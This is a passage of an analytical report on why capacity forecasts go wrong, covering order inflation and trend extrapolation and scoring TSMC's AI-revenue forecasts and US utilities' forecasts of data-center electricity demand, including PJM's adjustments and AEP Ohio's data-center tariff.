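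Bray and Mendelson looked for the bullwhip effect in 4,689 US public companies between 1974 and 2008. In about two-thirds of them, purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers. The median amplification was only 6.7% of the variability of demand, though the mean was 15.8%. These are averages over many ordinary years, and the effect is probably stronger in a shortage. Evertiq, an electronics trade publication, described manufacturers inflating their orders when suppliers began to ration parts, and suppliers expanding capacity in response. Seifert and Isaksson (2022) reported more double ordering after the pandemic shutdowns.

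Customers can also exaggerate their demand when they have only one supplier. The equipment supplier that Cohen and colleagues studied received 143 "soft orders", or non-binding purchase forecasts, from a chipmaker. The chipmaker cancelled 43 of them and changed the delivery date of 76 of the other 100. A supplier that counted every soft order as a sale would have forecast 43% too many. The chipmaker risked idling a whole factory if it asked for too few machines, while asking for too many cost it nothing directly. The forecasts covered 1999 to 2001, though, so some of the cancellations were probably due to the chip slump rather than exaggeration.

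In *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (2005), Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues followed more than 3,000 orders that one very large chipmaker placed with 78 suppliers. Suppliers delivered later if the chipmaker had often cancelled or rescheduled its orders, and the chipmaker gave more inflated forecasts to suppliers that had delivered late. Theory suggests that companies which expect to keep dealing with each other will be more honest because each can punish the other, but here the exaggeration continued even though both sides did so.

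Inflated orders make a planner's forecast too high only if the planner believes them. The supplier that Cohen and colleagues studied mostly ignored them. But a planner can also be too skeptical. Boeing's suppliers distrusted its optimistic forecast for 1997 and could not fill its large orders, although their caution looked wise a year later, after the Asian financial crisis. Utilities face a similar choice about how much to discount requests from data centers, some of which are duplicates.

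### Extending a trend past the bend

Rene Males, an EPRI director, recalled in EPRI Journal that when he took over load forecasting at the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison, its chairman told him he could just "take a ruler and draw a line". The chairman thought growth was so regular that a ten-year forecast could not be wrong by more than a year. That was reasonable while growth lasted. But if a utility builds for 7% annual growth and demand grows 2.5% a year, the capacity it finishes in year ten won't be needed for about another 17 years.

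Growth slows more predictably for new products, because they eventually run out of new customers. The simplest adoption curve is the logistic curve, where the ratio of people who have the product to people who will get it later grows at a constant rate. In the table's hypothetical example, this ratio grows 50% a year, and a planner extends the previous year's growth in customers.

| Share of eventual customers reached | Growth in the past year | Forecast ratio after 5 years | Forecast ratio after 10 years |
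|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 45% | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.7 | 4.7 |

Extrapolation works well early on, then fails badly with little warning. Suppose a company has 1 million customers. Its customer numbers would have grown 45% last year if the market will eventually reach 10 million customers, and 49.5% if it will reach 100 million. One unusual year could easily hide that difference, but after ten more years the company would have about 9 million customers in the smaller market and 37 million in the larger one.

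Knowing about the curve therefore doesn't help planners much unless they also know the size of the market. The mobile forecasters of 1995 expected the bend far too early, while the chip forecasters of 1995 and 2000 extended the trend for too long. The twelve western utilities may have done the same as the chip forecasters. Carvallo and colleagues found that the utilities that forecast the fastest growth had the slowest actual growth, which would make sense if they were extending local booms that had ended.

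### Prices and efficiency

A forecast can also go wrong because customers respond to prices, as National Economic Research Associates suggested had happened to US utilities in the 1970s. A rough calculation shows how much the strength of the response matters. Suppose the price of electricity doubles for good:

- If price sensitivity is −0.2, the highest figure that Carvallo and colleagues reported for four western utilities, demand falls to 2^(−0.2) = 87% of what it would have been. A planner who ignored the price rise would be 15% too high.
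- If it is −0.5, demand falls to 71%, and the same planner would be 41% too high.

A doubling of prices could explain all of NERC's 1977 error only if customers had responded at least twice as strongly as most of those utilities later assumed. Slower economic growth seems likely to have caused part of the error.

Planners knew about the problem by then. In 1978 EPRI Journal listed fuel prices, new rate designs, heat pumps, solar heating and tax incentives for conservation among the things that made demand uncertain. But planners had no good way to estimate how large the effects would be.

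When prices fall, the same mistake makes forecasts too low. It accounts for little of the error in mobile phone forecasts, though, because subscriber numbers rose far more than lower bills can explain. Falling chip prices usually make revenue forecasts too high.

### Forecasts written to win budgets or investors

Some forecasters want to persuade someone. The best-measured example is soft orders, which are forecasts that a chipmaker sends to a supplier partly to secure the supplier's capacity. There is less evidence about forecasts made for use inside companies. Van Mieghem noted that companies usually set sales staff's pay to make "meeting the numbers" more likely, and that capacity-planning software often accepts only one scenario, the "sales plan". A company can then plan a factory around a sales target, with no range around it. Some marketing managers also argue that "a customer lost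 once is lost forever", so the company should have enough capacity to serve every possible customer.

Incentives can also push forecasts down. Sales staff who earn a bonus for beating a target would like that target to be low, and utilities around 1990 also had reason to prefer low forecasts.

After a forecast has failed, finding a motive is much easier than showing that the motive changed the number. The sellers of WPPSS bonds and the head of Level 3 both benefited from high forecasts. So did the AT&T managers who won budgets by citing tenfold internet growth, but they believed the figure, partly because engineers who knew better kept quiet. EPRI's utility members also had a motive, since they wanted regulators to approve more plants. In the issue that presented EPRI's model, another EPRI director wrote that regulators generally recognized complaints about "gold-plating" as nonsense. Even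 so, the model may have been an honest attempt to find the cheapest reserve.

Exaggerating a forecast works best when the audience can't check it and won't need another from the same source. This describes bond buyers better than equipment suppliers.

### How to tell the causes apart

Almost all of these mechanisms could have produced a list of forecasts that were too high, so telling them apart requires other data, such as the planner's forecast range, private forecasts, cancelled orders and actual prices.

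| Mechanism | What to expect in the data | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs of error | Planned capacity differs from the planner's own median forecast, and the gap changes with the costs of shortage and excess | The median forecast is itself too high or too low on average |
| Regulated returns | Private utilities overbuild more than public ones, especially when allowed returns are well above the cost of capital | Public utilities overbuild just as much |
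| Double ordering and the bullwhip effect | Orders rise faster than final sales in a shortage, then customers cancel when supply improves | Customers take nearly everything they ordered and use it |
| Trend extrapolation | Forecasts are too high after unusually fast growth and too low after slow growth | Errors have no relation to recent growth |
| Ignored price and efficiency responses | The error mostly disappears when someone reruns the forecast with the actual price response and efficiency gains | The error remains |
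| Strategic forecasting | A company gives different figures to different audiences, each in its own favor | Its private forecasts match its public ones |

The twelve western utilities allow a crude version of the second test. City governments own the utilities in Los Angeles and Seattle, and both overestimated growth in energy use, as did nine of the other ten. Two public utilities are too few to settle this, but their overestimates make it look unlikely that regulated returns are the main cause. The chip industry's 2016 forecast, made during a weak period, was much too low, which fits trend extrapolation better than a constant wish to impress investors.

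In a boom, several causes of error may operate at once. During a shortage, customers order more than they need, which looks like faster growth, and a planner who assumes that growth will continue builds capacity for demand that never existed. Sales figures alone would not reveal the error until customers started to cancel. To detect it sooner, the planner would have to find out how much of what customers had already bought was in use.

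## How have the chip industry's forecasts of AI demand done since 2023?

Most chip industry forecasts since 2023 have underestimated AI demand. One-year forecasts of total sales for 2025 were about 5–10% too low, a modest error for this industry. But after two years, TSMC's AI revenue was more than twice what the company had forecast in 2023. Many of the most dramatic comparisons are between an old forecast and a newer one, so they show only that forecasters revised their expectations.

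### TSMC's forecasts of AI revenue

TSMC manufactures chips for almost all the companies that design AI accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models. In July 2023, on its *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), it said server processors for AI brought in about 6% of its revenue. It expected this revenue to grow close to 50% a year for five years and reach a low-teens percentage of the total. Mark Liu, then chairman, warned against extrapolating the "short-term frenzy" and said TSMC could not predict whether demand would flatten the next year. TSMC's model assumed that AI processors would make up a certain share of all data-center processors, and the company had not yet tested the model against real figures.

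The company has since revised its forecast several times. The January 2025 figures below are from the call text in *TSMC Reports Fourth Quarter EPS of NT$14.45 (+38.8%)!!!!* (Nenni, 2025), and the October 2025 remark is from Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

| Date | AI share of TSMC's revenue | Forecast growth of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | About 6% | Close to 50% a year for five years |
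| January 2025 | Close to the mid-teens in 2024 | Double in 2025; mid-40s % a year from 2024 to 2029 |
| October 2025 | – | "A little bit better" than the mid-40s |
| January 2026 | High teens in 2025 | Mid-to-high 50s % a year from 2024 to 2029 |
| July 2026 | – | "Stronger", with no figure |

TSMC's revenue grew 30% to $90 billion in 2024, so it was about $69 billion in 2023. AI's 6% share of that was about $4.2 billion. At the forecast growth rate of 50% a year, AI revenue would have reached $9.4 billion in 2025. If "high teens" means 17–19% of 2025 revenue, it actually reached $21–23 billion. The ratio of forecast to actual AI revenue is therefore 0.40–0.45, a log error of −0.8 to −0.9 after two years. AT&T's forecast of 900,000 mobile subscribers had a smaller log error per year.

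TSMC's 2023 definition of AI revenue included ordinary processors doing AI work, while its later one covers AI accelerators and the controllers for their memory. The change probably matters little, because TSMC said that revenue on the new definition more than tripled in 2024, which would put it below $4.5 billion in 2023. The original forecast's growth rate was also hard to reconcile with its forecast share of revenue. Growth of 50% a year for five years is a 7.6-fold rise, so the share would stay in the low teens only if total revenue more than tripled. TSMC was then forecasting total growth of 15–20% a year, which would multiply revenue by at most 2.5 over five years.

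TSMC's forecast that its AI accelerator revenue would double in 2025 was too high. Taipei Times (2025) put that revenue at about 15% of TSMC's total in 2024, or $13.5 billion, and it grew by roughly 55–70% in 2025. To double, it would have had to exceed a fifth of TSMC's total revenue. The size of the miss is uncertain because TSMC describes these shares loosely, but even a rise from 14% to 19% would fall short of doubling. TSMC did not overestimate demand, since customers wanted more chips than it could make, but it seems to have overestimated how many it could deliver.

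The January 2025 forecast also implied a sharp slowdown. If revenue had doubled in 2025, average growth of 45% a year over five years would have left only about 34% a year for the last four. The January 2026 forecast leaves 53–58% a year for those four years, only slightly below the growth in 2025. It raises expected revenue for 2029 by about half, from roughly $87 billion to $129 billion. TSMC has in effect stopped expecting growth to slow soon. Chip forecasters made the same assumption in 1995 and 2000, and their forecasts were far too high. Mobile forecasters did expect a slowdown in 1995, but their forecasts were far too low.

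### Forecasts with outcomes

In January 2025 TSMC forecast revenue growth close to the mid-20s percent for that year, and revenue grew 35.9%. For 2026, it forecast growth close to 30% in January, then raised that to above 30% in April, slightly above 40% in July and 44% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, above the top of the range TSMC had given in July, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the October call. The October forecast is close to a final result because only the fourth quarter remained, and TSMC's range for that quarter, $52.3–54.3 billion, can change the year's growth by less than a percentage point either way.

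Forecasters of the whole chip market also underestimated growth in 2025. Sales grew 25.6%. The consultancy Semiconductor Intelligence judged the research firm IDC's forecast of 15% the best public one, according to *Semiconductor Intelligence forecasts 30% semi growth this year* (Manners, 2026). Several other forecasters predicted 12–14%.

The main retrospective on longer forecasts is *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026). It comes from Creative Strategies, an analyst firm that sells such forecasts, and it promotes the firm's newer reports. Bajarin does not name the firms behind most of the old forecasts, so readers can't check how representative they are. But Bajarin separates outcomes from revised forecasts, and writes that "only an outcome proves the old forecast wrong". The table below includes three of the article's comparisons between old forecasts and reported sales.

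| Forecast made | Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | TSMC's AI revenue, 2025 | $9.4 billion (implied) | $21–23 billion | 0.40–0.45 | −0.8 to −0.9 |
| Late 2023 | Memory chip sales, 2024 | $130 billion | $165 billion | 0.79 | −0.24 |
| January 2024 | All chip sales, 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion | 1.02 | +0.02 |
| January 2024 | All chip sales, 2025 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion | 0.90 | −0.10 |
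| January 2025 | Contract chipmaking industry, 2025 | +10% | +16% | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| January 2025 | TSMC's total revenue, 2025 | about +25% | +35.9% | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| Late 2024 or early 2025 | All chip sales, 2025 (IDC) | +15% | +25.6% | 0.92 | −0.09 |
| January 2026 | TSMC's total revenue, 2026 | about +30% | about +44% (October guidance) | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The errors for total sales are smaller than the chip industry's average of 0.16 in the nine earlier years scored above. But as in 2020, the accurate total doesn't show a large shift in what customers were buying. The forecast of all chip sales in 2024 was almost exactly right, although memory sales were 27% higher than forecast. Contract chipmaking grew only 6% that year, less than initially projected, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Projects 20% Revenue CAGR Over the Next Five Years* (2025). Demand for phones, cars and other products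 recovered slowly while demand for AI chips soared.

TSMC's guidance for its total revenue was less accurate in both 2025 and 2026 than assuming that the previous year's growth would continue. The guidance had log errors of −0.08 for 2025 and −0.10 for 2026, while that assumption would have had errors of −0.04 and −0.06. The same assumption would have failed badly for AI accelerators alone, because it would have meant predicting another tripling in 2025.

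Forecasts of the whole chip market for 2026 vary widely. Early in the year, Manners listed five, ranging from 9.5% growth, in a model that extends historical trends, to Semiconductor Intelligence's 30%. WSTS expected 26.3%. Future Horizons, whose optimism had won the award for 2021, was near the bottom with 12%. By July, Bajarin forecast total sales of $1.79 trillion for 2026, which would be growth of 125%. If that is roughly right, even the highest of the five forecasts put sales more than 40% too low. TSMC has raised its forecast of the market in 2030 from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, but Bajarin expects sales to exceed $1.5 trillion four years earlier.

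### Forecasts that analysts have since revised

The most quoted error concerns advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory chips into one AI accelerator. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. In August 2023 an unnamed forecaster put the industry's CoWoS capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month and expected it to reach 25,000–30,000 in 2025. By January 2025 one model put TSMC's capacity alone at more than 80,000 by the end of that year. The second forecast for 2025 is about three times the first, but both are estimates and they don't cover quite the same companies or months, so the difference is a revision rather than a measured error.

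Forecasts of when the packaging shortage would end provide a more solid test. The August 2023 forecaster saw little chance of a serious bottleneck after 2024. TSMC said in July 2023 that it would double CoWoS capacity in 2024 and that the shortage would probably ease towards the end of that year. In July 2026, Wei told investors that packaging capacity was still so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and that he would welcome competitors who could take some of the work. TSMC's date was therefore wrong by at least a year and a half, even though the company appears to have built packaging capacity much faster than the outside forecaster expected.

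Memory forecasters treated 2024 as an ordinary recovery that would level off when prices returned to normal. They missed that each AI accelerator needs a lot of memory, both stacked memory beside the processor and standard memory in the rest of the server. Making stacked memory also took up factory capacity that would otherwise have been used for standard memory. All the later estimates in this table come from Bajarin.

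| Forecast made | Measure | Old forecast | Later estimate | Old ÷ later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | CoWoS capacity in 2025, wafers a month | 25,000–30,000 | above 80,000 | below 0.31–0.38 |
| June 2023 | AI computing chips, 2027 | $125 billion | $720–770 billion | 0.16–0.17 |
| 2024 | DRAM and flash memory, 2025 | $206 billion | $230–240 billion | 0.86–0.90 |
| 2024 | DRAM and flash memory, 2026 | $214 billion | $550–570 billion | 0.38–0.39 |
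| 2024 | DRAM and flash memory, 2027 | $214 billion | $800–850 billion | 0.25–0.27 |
| May 2024 | Data-center investment, 2027 | $500 billion | $1,180 billion (seven companies) | 0.42 |

Some of these old forecasts will almost certainly prove too low. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, reported $75.2 billion of data-center revenue in a single quarter of 2026, which is 60% of the June 2023 forecast for revenue from all AI computing chips in 2027. Nvidia's figure also includes networking and complete systems, but that can't explain the whole gap. The later estimates are much less certain. The retrospective gives two figures for AI computing chips in 2027, $720 billion in its summary and $770 billion further down.

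Higher prices account for much of the expected growth. Bajarin expects the number of chips sold to rise only 25–30% between 2025 and 2028, while the average price nearly triples. Part of the price rise reflects a shift to larger and more complex chips, each of which needs more factory capacity. But a memory maker whose revenue doubles because a shortage raises prices processes no more wafers than before. So the memory forecasts may have predicted the number of factories needed much better than they predicted revenue.

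### Why TSMC builds less than customers ask for

To plan capacity, TSMC adds up what its customers say they will need and separately estimates the whole market, but the two totals don't match. Wei said in July 2026 that he believes each customer is telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Chief executives are supposed to be aggressive, he said, so each expects to do well. For example, if three rival chip designers each expect to win half of a market for 100 chips, together they will ask TSMC for 150. Telecom companies made the same mistake with fiber in the late 1990s, when each expected to fill its own network.

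Wei therefore also questions the cloud companies that buy from his customers. In January 2026 he said that they had shown him evidence that AI was increasing their revenue, and that he had checked their finances and found them "very rich". He had also looked at supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling equipment. By July TSMC was checking the progress of individual data centers to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October, according to 张, it was sending teams to inspect construction and power supplies at US sites. The teams reported that the cloud companies were well prepared.

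These checks test whether a customer can pay for the chips and plug them in. They are less useful for judging whether anyone will use the chips enough to justify the cost, because most of the evidence of use comes from cloud companies that want TSMC to build more.

Even when TSMC believes demand is real, it has reason to hold back because overbuilding is expensive. Wei said he was "very nervous" about investing $52–56 billion in 2026 and that a careless decision would be a disaster. A shortage costs TSMC relatively little, because a customer needs about five years to adapt its designs to another manufacturer and increase production there, so it will usually wait. Under the newsvendor rule, a company that loses more from overbuilding than from a shortage should build less than its median forecast of demand. Wendell Huang, the finance chief, also attributed part of TSMC's profitability to high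 use of its capacity.

TSMC's spending fits this account. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from its reported totals, and those for 2026 from its October guidance.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $30.45 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 33% |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (planned) | 34–36% |

TSMC's spending fell slightly in 2024, while AI revenue more than tripled. Since then, spending has grown roughly in line with sales, so TSMC has not been building far ahead of its existing business. TSMC planned to spend $38–42 billion in 2025, and that plan was accurate. In July it raised its 2026 plan from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, partly because customers were pressing for more capacity and partly because manufacturing tools had become more expensive.

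Competition may be making the company less cautious. In October 2026 Wei said that TSMC did not want to leave business to others, and announced another factory in Taiwan for 2028. TSMC was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project linked to Elon Musk. But it still doesn't try to meet every request in full, even those from AI companies, such as the reported request by OpenAI's Sam Altman for new factories.

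### Caution, surprise or shortage?

Deliberate caution explains some of the low guidance. Companies like to beat the figures they give investors, and Wei said in January 2026 that "we used to be conservative". But if caution were the whole explanation, TSMC would have privately expected more demand and built more packaging capacity to meet it, and it would not have predicted that the packaging shortage would end in 2024. Caution also doesn't easily explain why the forecast for accelerators in 2025 was too high.

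TSMC was evidently surprised by how much AI demand grew after 2023. In 2023 AI provided only 6% of its revenue, and the rest of its business was shrinking. On the call where it gave its first five-year AI forecast, TSMC also said it expected its 2023 revenue to fall by about 10%, rather than by a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, and that it would spend near the bottom of its planned range. The decisions that limited supply in 2026 date largely from that slump. Later surprises came from new uses of AI. In 2026 TSMC said that agentic AI, which carries out tasks rather than just answering questions, was also increasing demand for ordinary server processors, which its accelerator forecasts don't cover.

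The shortage makes the most recent forecasts hard to score. Wei said in January that the year's investment would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, because new factories would not produce in volume until 2028 or 2029. So when TSMC raised its 2026 guidance from 30% to 44%, it had found ways to get more wafers out of existing factories or earn more from each. Demand already exceeded what TSMC could supply, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean it had learned much about demand. An analyst on the January call estimated that TSMC's average revenue per wafer had risen around 20% in 2025. If so, the number of wafers grew only about 13% that year, while revenue grew 36%.

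Nobody outside TSMC knows how much demand it can't meet. In July an analyst suggested that customers wanted 30–50% more of the most advanced chips than TSMC could make. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". If customers are inflating their orders, even actual sales could overstate demand.

Double ordering would be hard to spot in TSMC's order book. A chip designer can't easily place the same order with two manufacturers, since it has to adapt the design to each. The duplication would more likely come from a cloud company that was worried about delays and ordered accelerators from two designers, intending to keep whichever arrived first. Both designers would then order chips from TSMC in good faith, and TSMC would count the same demand twice. The clearest sign would be several designers cutting or postponing orders at about the same time once supply improved. Before that, TSMC's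 inspectors might notice chips in warehouses or in racks without power.

They would be less likely to notice chips that cloud companies had installed but hardly used. Business customers have been slower to adopt AI than some forecasters expected. Bajarin cites one survey of technology executives that pointed to nearly universal use by the end of 2024. Later surveys found only 30% of companies using it in production in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Businesses are only one source of demand, and those that use AI have spent more than expected, so these figures don't show that chips are idle.

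By October 2026 TSMC had reported no sign of excess stock at its customers' data centers. This is reassuring about the next few quarters but weak evidence about demand in 2028, when much of the new capacity will open. Demand can fall quickly, as it did when the chip boom of 2000 turned into a slump within months.

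## How reliable are utilities' forecasts of electricity demand from AI data centers?

Utilities' forecasts of data-center demand have been fairly accurate a few months ahead. Nobody can yet check their much larger forecasts for 2030 and later, which depend partly on requests from developers, most of which will probably never become load. Forecasts of computers' electricity use were usually too high until about 2017, while chipmakers have mostly underestimated AI demand.

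### Computers and electricity before the AI boom

*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprinted a Forbes article from May 1999 by Peter Huber and Mills, a consultant. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 billion kWh a year, about 8% of US electricity, and that all digital equipment used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within ten years.

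This would have required total electricity use to rise by 74% in ten years, or 5.7% a year, if the other 87% of use had stayed constant and become half of the total. US electricity sales actually grew 0.85% a year in the 2000s.

The article assumed that a typical computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. Researchers from Berkeley Lab and others replied that a computer and monitor drew about 150 watts. The article claimed that the average user, who was online for 12 hours a week, used 1,000 kWh a year. At 150 watts, that user would use 94 kWh. The article also repeated the claim that web traffic was doubling every three months.

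In December 1999 a Berkeley Lab memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, replaced Mills's assumptions with measurements where possible and cut his estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of eight, to about 1% of the US total. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, Koomey (2000) estimated that all office, telecom and network equipment accounted for about 3%, including the electricity used to make it. Koomey also pointed out that growth in electricity sales had slowed since 1995, as the internet took off.

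Both sides had sponsors with an interest in the answer. According to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, a group funded by the coal industry had commissioned Mills's report, while Lovins's institute promoted energy efficiency. But Berkeley Lab had measurements, and American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* found no supporting documentation for the projected jump to 50%. Even if digital equipment had reached 5% of US electricity use by 2009, the forecast would have been ten times too high, a log error of +2.3.

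Utilities don't seem to have believed Mills, since in 2000 NERC forecast that demand would grow only 1.9% a year. Newspapers were less careful, and Berkeley Lab's *Data center energy use* (2002) mentioned headlines that blamed the internet for California's electricity crisis.

The US Environmental Protection Agency came closer in a 2007 report to Congress. It estimated that data centers had used 61 billion kWh in 2006 and would use more than 100 billion in 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its current pace. Later Berkeley Lab estimates suggest that they actually used just under 70 billion in 2011, so the forecast was about 50% too high (a log error of +0.4). A forecast of no change from 2006 would have been about 10% too low. The agency also published scenarios with faster efficiency gains, so its main figure was partly a warning about what would happen without them.

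Efficiency did improve faster. Companies ran more work on each server and moved that work from their own server rooms to large cloud sites that used less electricity for cooling. The 2008 recession also slowed sales of new servers. Berkeley Lab estimated in 2016 that data centers' electricity use had risen only 4% between 2010 and 2014, and expected it to rise another 4% by 2020, to 73 billion kWh.

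This time the forecast was too low. In 2024 the Lab estimated that use had risen from 76 billion kWh in 2018 to 176 billion in 2023, as servers with AI accelerators spread. The people who had been right about Mills were slow to see that demand was outpacing gains in efficiency, much as utilities were slow to see growth stop in the 1970s.

### What planners expect now

Forecasts of total electricity demand have risen quickly since 2021, mostly because of data centers.

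| Forecast | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| US utility plans, growth in load from 2021 to 2035 | 8.2% (January 2021) | 23.9% (June 2024) |
| NERC, ten-year increase in summer peak demand | 132 GW (2024 assessment) | 224 GW (2025 assessment) |
| PJM, ten-year growth in summer peak demand | 0.3% a year (2021) | 3.6% a year (2026) |

The growth in US utility plans works out to about 0.6% a year in the first case and 1.5% in the second. US electricity use grew roughly 2% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to the EIA, so the utilities' 2024 plans look low so far, if anything. But two years are a poor test of a forecast for 2035.

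PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Mooney estimated in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) that PJM had about 40% of data centers. Behr reported in *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* (2026) that PJM had expected almost no growth only five years earlier. At 0.3% a year, peak demand would grow 3% in ten years. PJM's latest forecast (2026) is for a 42% increase, from about 156 gigawatts (GW) to 222 GW.

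Most of that growth is still to come. The starting figure is below PJM's record peak of 165 GW, which PJM says was set in 2006, although forecasts assume more typical weather than on a record day. Forecast growth also varies by zone, from 1.6% a year or less in half of PJM's zones to 6.4% in the fastest-growing one.

PJM has begun to check its data-center forecasts against actual load. PJM (2026) compared the forecast it published in January 2025 with the peak that utilities reported for that July.

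| Zone | Forecast, MW | Actual, MW | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mainly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | 0.89 |
| American Electric Power (AEP) | 1,761 | 1,726 | 1.02 |
| Commonwealth Edison (Chicago) | 546 | 623 | 0.88 |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | 1.13 |
| **Together** | **7,566** | **8,167** | **0.93** |

The forecast total was about 7% too low, a log error of −0.08. But Boyd (2026) notes in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the actual figures come from the utilities themselves, and that the forecasts may include some large customers other than data centers. The forecast was also made only six months ahead, and anything that used power in July 2025 must have been well under construction in January.

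PJM's forecast for 2030 is much harder to get right. PJM expects Dominion's share of data-center load to fall from 68% in 2025 to 36% in 2030, so most of the growth would be in places where utilities have little experience forecasting data-center demand.

### From request to forecast

A developer that wants to build a data center sends the local utility a large-load request, an application to connect a very big customer. The utility then has to estimate how much of the requested power the developer will use, and when. Suppose a utility has requests for 10 GW:

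| Step | Assumption | GW left |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the requests | – | 10 |
| Remove duplicates | Half are copies of other requests | 5 |
| Remove projects that will fail | Developers build 60% of the rest | 3 |
| Allow for unused capacity | Data centers use 70% of their connected power | 2.1 |

A forecast that included all 10 GW would be almost five times too high. The result also depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can measure well. If 20% of requests were duplicates, developers built 80% of the rest, and the completed data centers used 80% of the power requested for them, demand would be 5.1 GW. With 70% duplicates, 40% built and 60% used, demand would be 0.7 GW.

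Developers often file duplicate requests as they look for the best site and the earliest connection. Altoona Mirror's *Pa power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) describes "ghost projects", which are proposals that a developer files with several utilities while intending to build only one. Each utility sees one plausible request. PJM can check for duplicates within its own area, but it may not know that a project proposed in Ohio has also been proposed in Texas.

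PJM's method for its 2026 forecast shows how a planner handles these problems in practice. According to Mooney, utilities submitted their requests in September 2025, and PJM then adjusted them in several steps:

- It called a project "firm" if the customer had signed a service agreement or construction commitment, and "non-firm" if not.
- It assumed that a data center would take at least three years to reach full demand.
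- It assumed that a data center would use 70% of its requested capacity, unless the utility had evidence for another figure.
- For most utilities, it counted no non-firm load before 2030 and cut later non-firm load by half.
- It reduced non-firm load further because the total was far more than national projections could support.

For example, a firm project of 1,000 megawatts (MW) would add 700 MW after three years. The same project without a commitment would add nothing before 2030 and at most 350 MW afterwards.

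The national check addresses duplicates that no single utility can see, but it isn't independent evidence of demand. PJM drew on material from consultancies such as McKinsey and BCG, which presumably hear about many of the same projects. PJM concluded that data-center load in its area could grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030.

Planners also differ on what share of its connected power a data center uses. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, found that data centers had drawn about half the power they requested, and it used that share in its April 2025 forecast. Together with other adjustments, this cut the forecast peak for 2031 from 218 GW to about 145 GW. Texas's record peak at the time was 85.5 GW.

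AEP, which owns utilities from Texas to Virginia, used a much higher share for Ohio. Its *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025) multiplied new requests there by 85% because customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for. A year earlier, AEP had used 60%, the minimum at the time. The change raised the forecast for each requested gigawatt by more than 40%, although there is no evidence that data centers had started to use more of their capacity.

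A minimum bill shows what a customer must pay for, which may differ from what it uses. AEP had some evidence for a high figure, since its data centers' average use was at least 80% of their peak, and as much as 95% at the largest sites. But AEP's measure doesn't account for how much capacity a site contracted for. A site that contracts for 1,000 MW and runs steadily at 500 MW would score almost 100% on AEP's measure and 50% on ERCOT's.

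The size of each request adds to the uncertainty. Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg, in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*, note that one campus can need as much electricity as a small city. Suppose a utility has 36 requests of 360 MW each, close to the average in Ohio, and each has an independent 50% chance of going ahead. The expected load is about 6.5 GW, with a standard deviation of 1.1 GW. In practice the outcomes are correlated, because a fall in AI investment would affect most of the projects at once, so the range should be much wider.

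### What happened when Ohio asked for money

AEP Ohio provides the best available evidence of what happens to requests for power when they start to cost money. The utility stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because the grid there was full. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2025, 50 customers were waiting for a total of 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand.

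That July the state's regulator approved a tariff, a set of prices and contract terms, for data centers. A customer first had to pay for a study of its project. It then had to sign a 12-year contract with a penalty of three years' payments for leaving early, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Customers without strong credit had to post collateral equal to half their minimum charges. Any customer that missed a deadline went to the back of the line, according to the law firm Vorys.

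| Stage | GW |
|---|---|
| Requests waiting, 2025 | 30–38 |
| Requests with a paid study, September 2025 | 13.0 |
| Load that AEP added to its forecast for PJM, September 2025 | 11.1 |
| Contracts signed, February 2026 | 5.6 |

More than 80% of the requested load disappeared within months. AEP had already removed most of that load from its forecast, but the remaining 11.1 GW was still twice what customers signed for. Applying the same 85% multiplier to the signed contracts gives 4.8 GW, and the forecast was 2.3 times that amount. These ratios compare the forecast with contracts rather than actual load, so the final error could be larger or smaller.

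Zach Miller, who manages data-center connections for AEP Ohio, told Tomich that the rules had separated real projects from "tire kickers". They probably did, but some serious customers may have left too. In a letter that November, AEP Ohio (2025) told customers that it could not serve any of the 13 GW until a new transmission line opened, in about late 2031. Some would have to wait until at least 2033. Even a developer with a real project had good reason to go elsewhere if it wanted to run AI chips in 2028.

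The letter doesn't explain all the withdrawals. Customers outside central Ohio didn't face the later date, yet they signed for only 25% of the load they had asked AEP to study, compared with 49% in central Ohio. The figures don't show how many customers withdrew because of the delay, because of the price or because they had never planned to build.

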